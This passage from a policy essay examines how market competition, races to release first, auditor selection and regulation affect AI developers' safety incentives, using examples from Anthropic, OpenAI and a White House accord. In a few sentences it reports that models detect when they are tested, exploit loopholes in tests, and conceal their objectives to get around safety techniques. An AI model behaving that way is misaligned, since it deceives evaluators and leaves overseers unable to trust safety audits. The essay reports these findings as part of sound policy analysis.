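Business customers can change AI models quickly. Vercel is a platform that lets software developers switch between models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, handled 13 per cent of the text there in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, which means many customers are willing to pay extra for a model they consider better. We can't tell from this spending whether they would also pay extra for a safer one.

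In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) expects large companies to choose the safer of two equally capable models. He suggests that some may be slower to adopt Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, than a comparable version of ChatGPT. He also expects buyers to become better informed as researchers publish more tests and governments require more disclosure. In his view, a market with few developers gives customers too little choice to act on this information.

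The history Frazier offers in support is weak evidence about safety. His main example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph and charged 38 cents for ten words when a customer in England paid 25 cents for twenty. This example concerns price, and the cheaper English service was also a monopoly, run by the Post Office. Frazier also concedes that more developers may make a loss of control or the theft of a model more likely.

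His argument is much stronger for faults that hurt the customer. A company that uses a model thousands of times a day soon learns how often the model invents facts or deletes the wrong file, much as English family doctors learned which hospitals treated their patients well. Customers would also find a leak of confidential data hard to forgive. Large buyers have some power to demand improvements. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over a year, and The New Republic reports that two customers account for about a fifth of its revenue.

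But customers can also push against a safeguard that protects other people. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days to detect misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers disliked this. In August OpenAI offered to keep no such data, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on an alternative. Under the new system, which Anthropic began to introduce in November, customers store the data on their own servers, and Anthropic's software periodically checks it for signs of a cyberattack. If the software finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot look at the data.

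The customers objected because they wanted to protect their secrets. That is a legitimate reason, unlike a driver's wish for a dirty car to pass its emissions test, since protecting customers' secrets is part of keeping them safe. The original rule mainly protected third parties, such as the victims of a hacker using Claude. Competition helped the customers, possibly at the expense of those third parties. We can't yet tell whether the new checks catch less misuse than the old ones. If they catch as much, the customers' freedom to leave led Anthropic to a better safeguard.

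Customers cannot learn about very rare dangers from experience, because a catastrophe may have no smaller precursor, so they have to rely on tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A buyer who compared published scores might therefore choose the model that is best at passing tests rather than the safest one. Anthropic acknowledges that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release.

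Customers' freedom to leave therefore gives AI developers a reason to fix everyday faults, but not to prevent harm to outsiders. It may even discourage safeguards that customers find inconvenient.

### A prize for being first

Structural biologists rushed their work because the first to publish got most of the credit, a rival might be close behind, and checking took time. The same pressures apply to AI developers, although the size of the reward for being first is less clear.

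Their rivals are close. Open models trail the best paid ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechCentral.ie. No paid model has stayed in the lead for long. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Musk's company but said the lead could be brief. In the next quarter, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 to 45 per cent.

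One could argue that such short leads make the race less dangerous. Unlike a biologist who publishes a discovery second, a company that loses first place in March may regain it in June, so no single release is worth risking a disaster.

However, a short lead also makes each week of it more valuable. Suppose a new model will be the best available until a rival releases a better one in 26 weeks. If its developer spends six more weeks on safety tests, the model loses 23 per cent of its time in the lead. A product with a five-year lead would lose only 2 per cent from the same delay. Managers who expect to be overtaken soon therefore have a strong reason to release now and fix problems later.

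Investors did not seem to regard a delay of a few weeks as a disaster. Anthropic disclosed its training delay before its share offering, yet sold the shares for $83, above its projected range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and had fallen to around $86 a few days later. This is weak evidence, since investors might have paid even more without the delay. After the offering, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business pressure, though that promise will be harder to keep when it becomes expensive.

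The largest prize may be the ability to automate AI research. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that this is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If a model can improve its successor, a small lead might become a large one. Suppose one company is a month behind another on the same path and each advances one unit a month, so the gap is one unit. If each becomes ten times as fast once it automates its research, the follower will still be only a month behind, but the gap will have grown to ten units by the time it automates.

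Whether the gap lasts depends on how quickly the follower can learn what the leader discovered. If the follower can copy most of the work within weeks, the leader's advantage is again brief. If the leader can keep its discoveries secret, or use its advantage to win most customers for good, arriving first might be worth almost any risk to the company. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, but a company that suspects the advantage would last has a reason to hurry.

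Faster research would also leave less time for safety work on each model. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

This mechanism carries over fully to AI developers, and more clearly than any of the others. The companies' pauses in 2026 are the best evidence against it, but they lasted weeks. A race can also make a company less careful while leaving it able to stop.

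### Customers choosing lenient inspectors

Under the White House Accord, AI developers hire their own auditors or evaluators, much as New York's drivers choose their testing stations. An evaluator funded by donations does not need the company's fees, but it still needs access to the company's models and staff. The company can give that access to a more agreeable evaluator instead.

An AI auditor may depend on each client even more than an emissions-testing station does. A station that fails one car risks losing one customer among hundreds. Only six companies signed the accord, and an auditor that earned its income equally from three of them would lose a third of it if one left.

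Leniency would also be harder to detect. Bennett and colleagues found it in New York by comparing 28 million tests, but a handful of developers will produce far too few audits for such a comparison. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company expects this may make their safety harder to measure. If an auditor misses a danger, outsiders won't know whether the auditor was too lenient or the model deceived it.

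Still, AI developers may want strict auditors for the same reason nuclear operators do, since an accident at one company could bring tighter rules for all of them. METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses at OpenAI, so the first evaluators have not just approved whatever they saw.

Insurers could give auditors another reason to be strict, because insurers lose money if they trust a lenient audit. National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with insurers first excluding the risk from ordinary policies and later selling separate cover for it. But an insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it would look hardest for common, less costly accidents rather than the worst ones.

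The mechanism partly carries over to AI developers. The conditions that could make auditors lenient exist, but there is no good evidence yet that auditors have become lenient, and governments could still change who selects them.

| Mechanism | Does it carry over? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less to lose from failure | Partly | A collapse in valuations, or a way to make developers pay for more of the harm |
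| Less money for safety | Hardly, for the richest developers | Investors losing confidence while computing bills stay fixed |
| Customers leaving unsafe firms | For faults that hurt customers | Buyers becoming liable for harm to others |
| A prize for being first | Fully | A common limit on speed, or leads that rivals can erase at once |
| Customers choosing lenient inspectors | Partly | A public authority choosing the auditors |

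### Minimum standards

The FAA must certify each aircraft design and can ground a dangerous airline, but no American agency has to approve an AI model before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue and order it to withdraw a model. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

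These laws differ greatly in their maximum penalties. At the pace of its first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would earn about $44 billion in a year, so the largest possible European fine would be about $1.3 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the company earned about every 12 minutes. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a decision about a major release, although the bad publicity might.

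Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that standards should be enforceable because a voluntary code is only as effective as its weakest participant. It suggests copying industries in which companies help write the rules but a government agency supervises them. This arrangement uses the companies' expertise without letting each one choose its own inspector. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, whose code the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

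Frazier argues against strict rules because regulators tend to treat new risks more severely than familiar ones, and may therefore delay products that are safer than those already in use. Strict rules may also discourage developers from trying better safety methods that regulators did not foresee. Flying became much safer under strict rules, which suggests that they need not stop progress. But the FAA could draw on decades of accident investigations. AI regulators know far less about what causes a dangerous failure, and the tests they would use are becoming less reliable. This is a good reason to begin with incident reports and access for outside inspectors, and to add detailed technical standards as evidence accumulates.

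A minimum standard can also restore the advantage of being careful. In the extended bank example, prudence lost that advantage because a faster rival might take the firm's business. If every rival has to make the same checks, being careful no longer adds to that risk, so *q* falls to zero and prudence is again worth 30 against 29.7 for the gamble. But a rule has this effect only for the companies it covers, and American regulators may be unable to reach some of the developers whose open models trail the leaders by four months.
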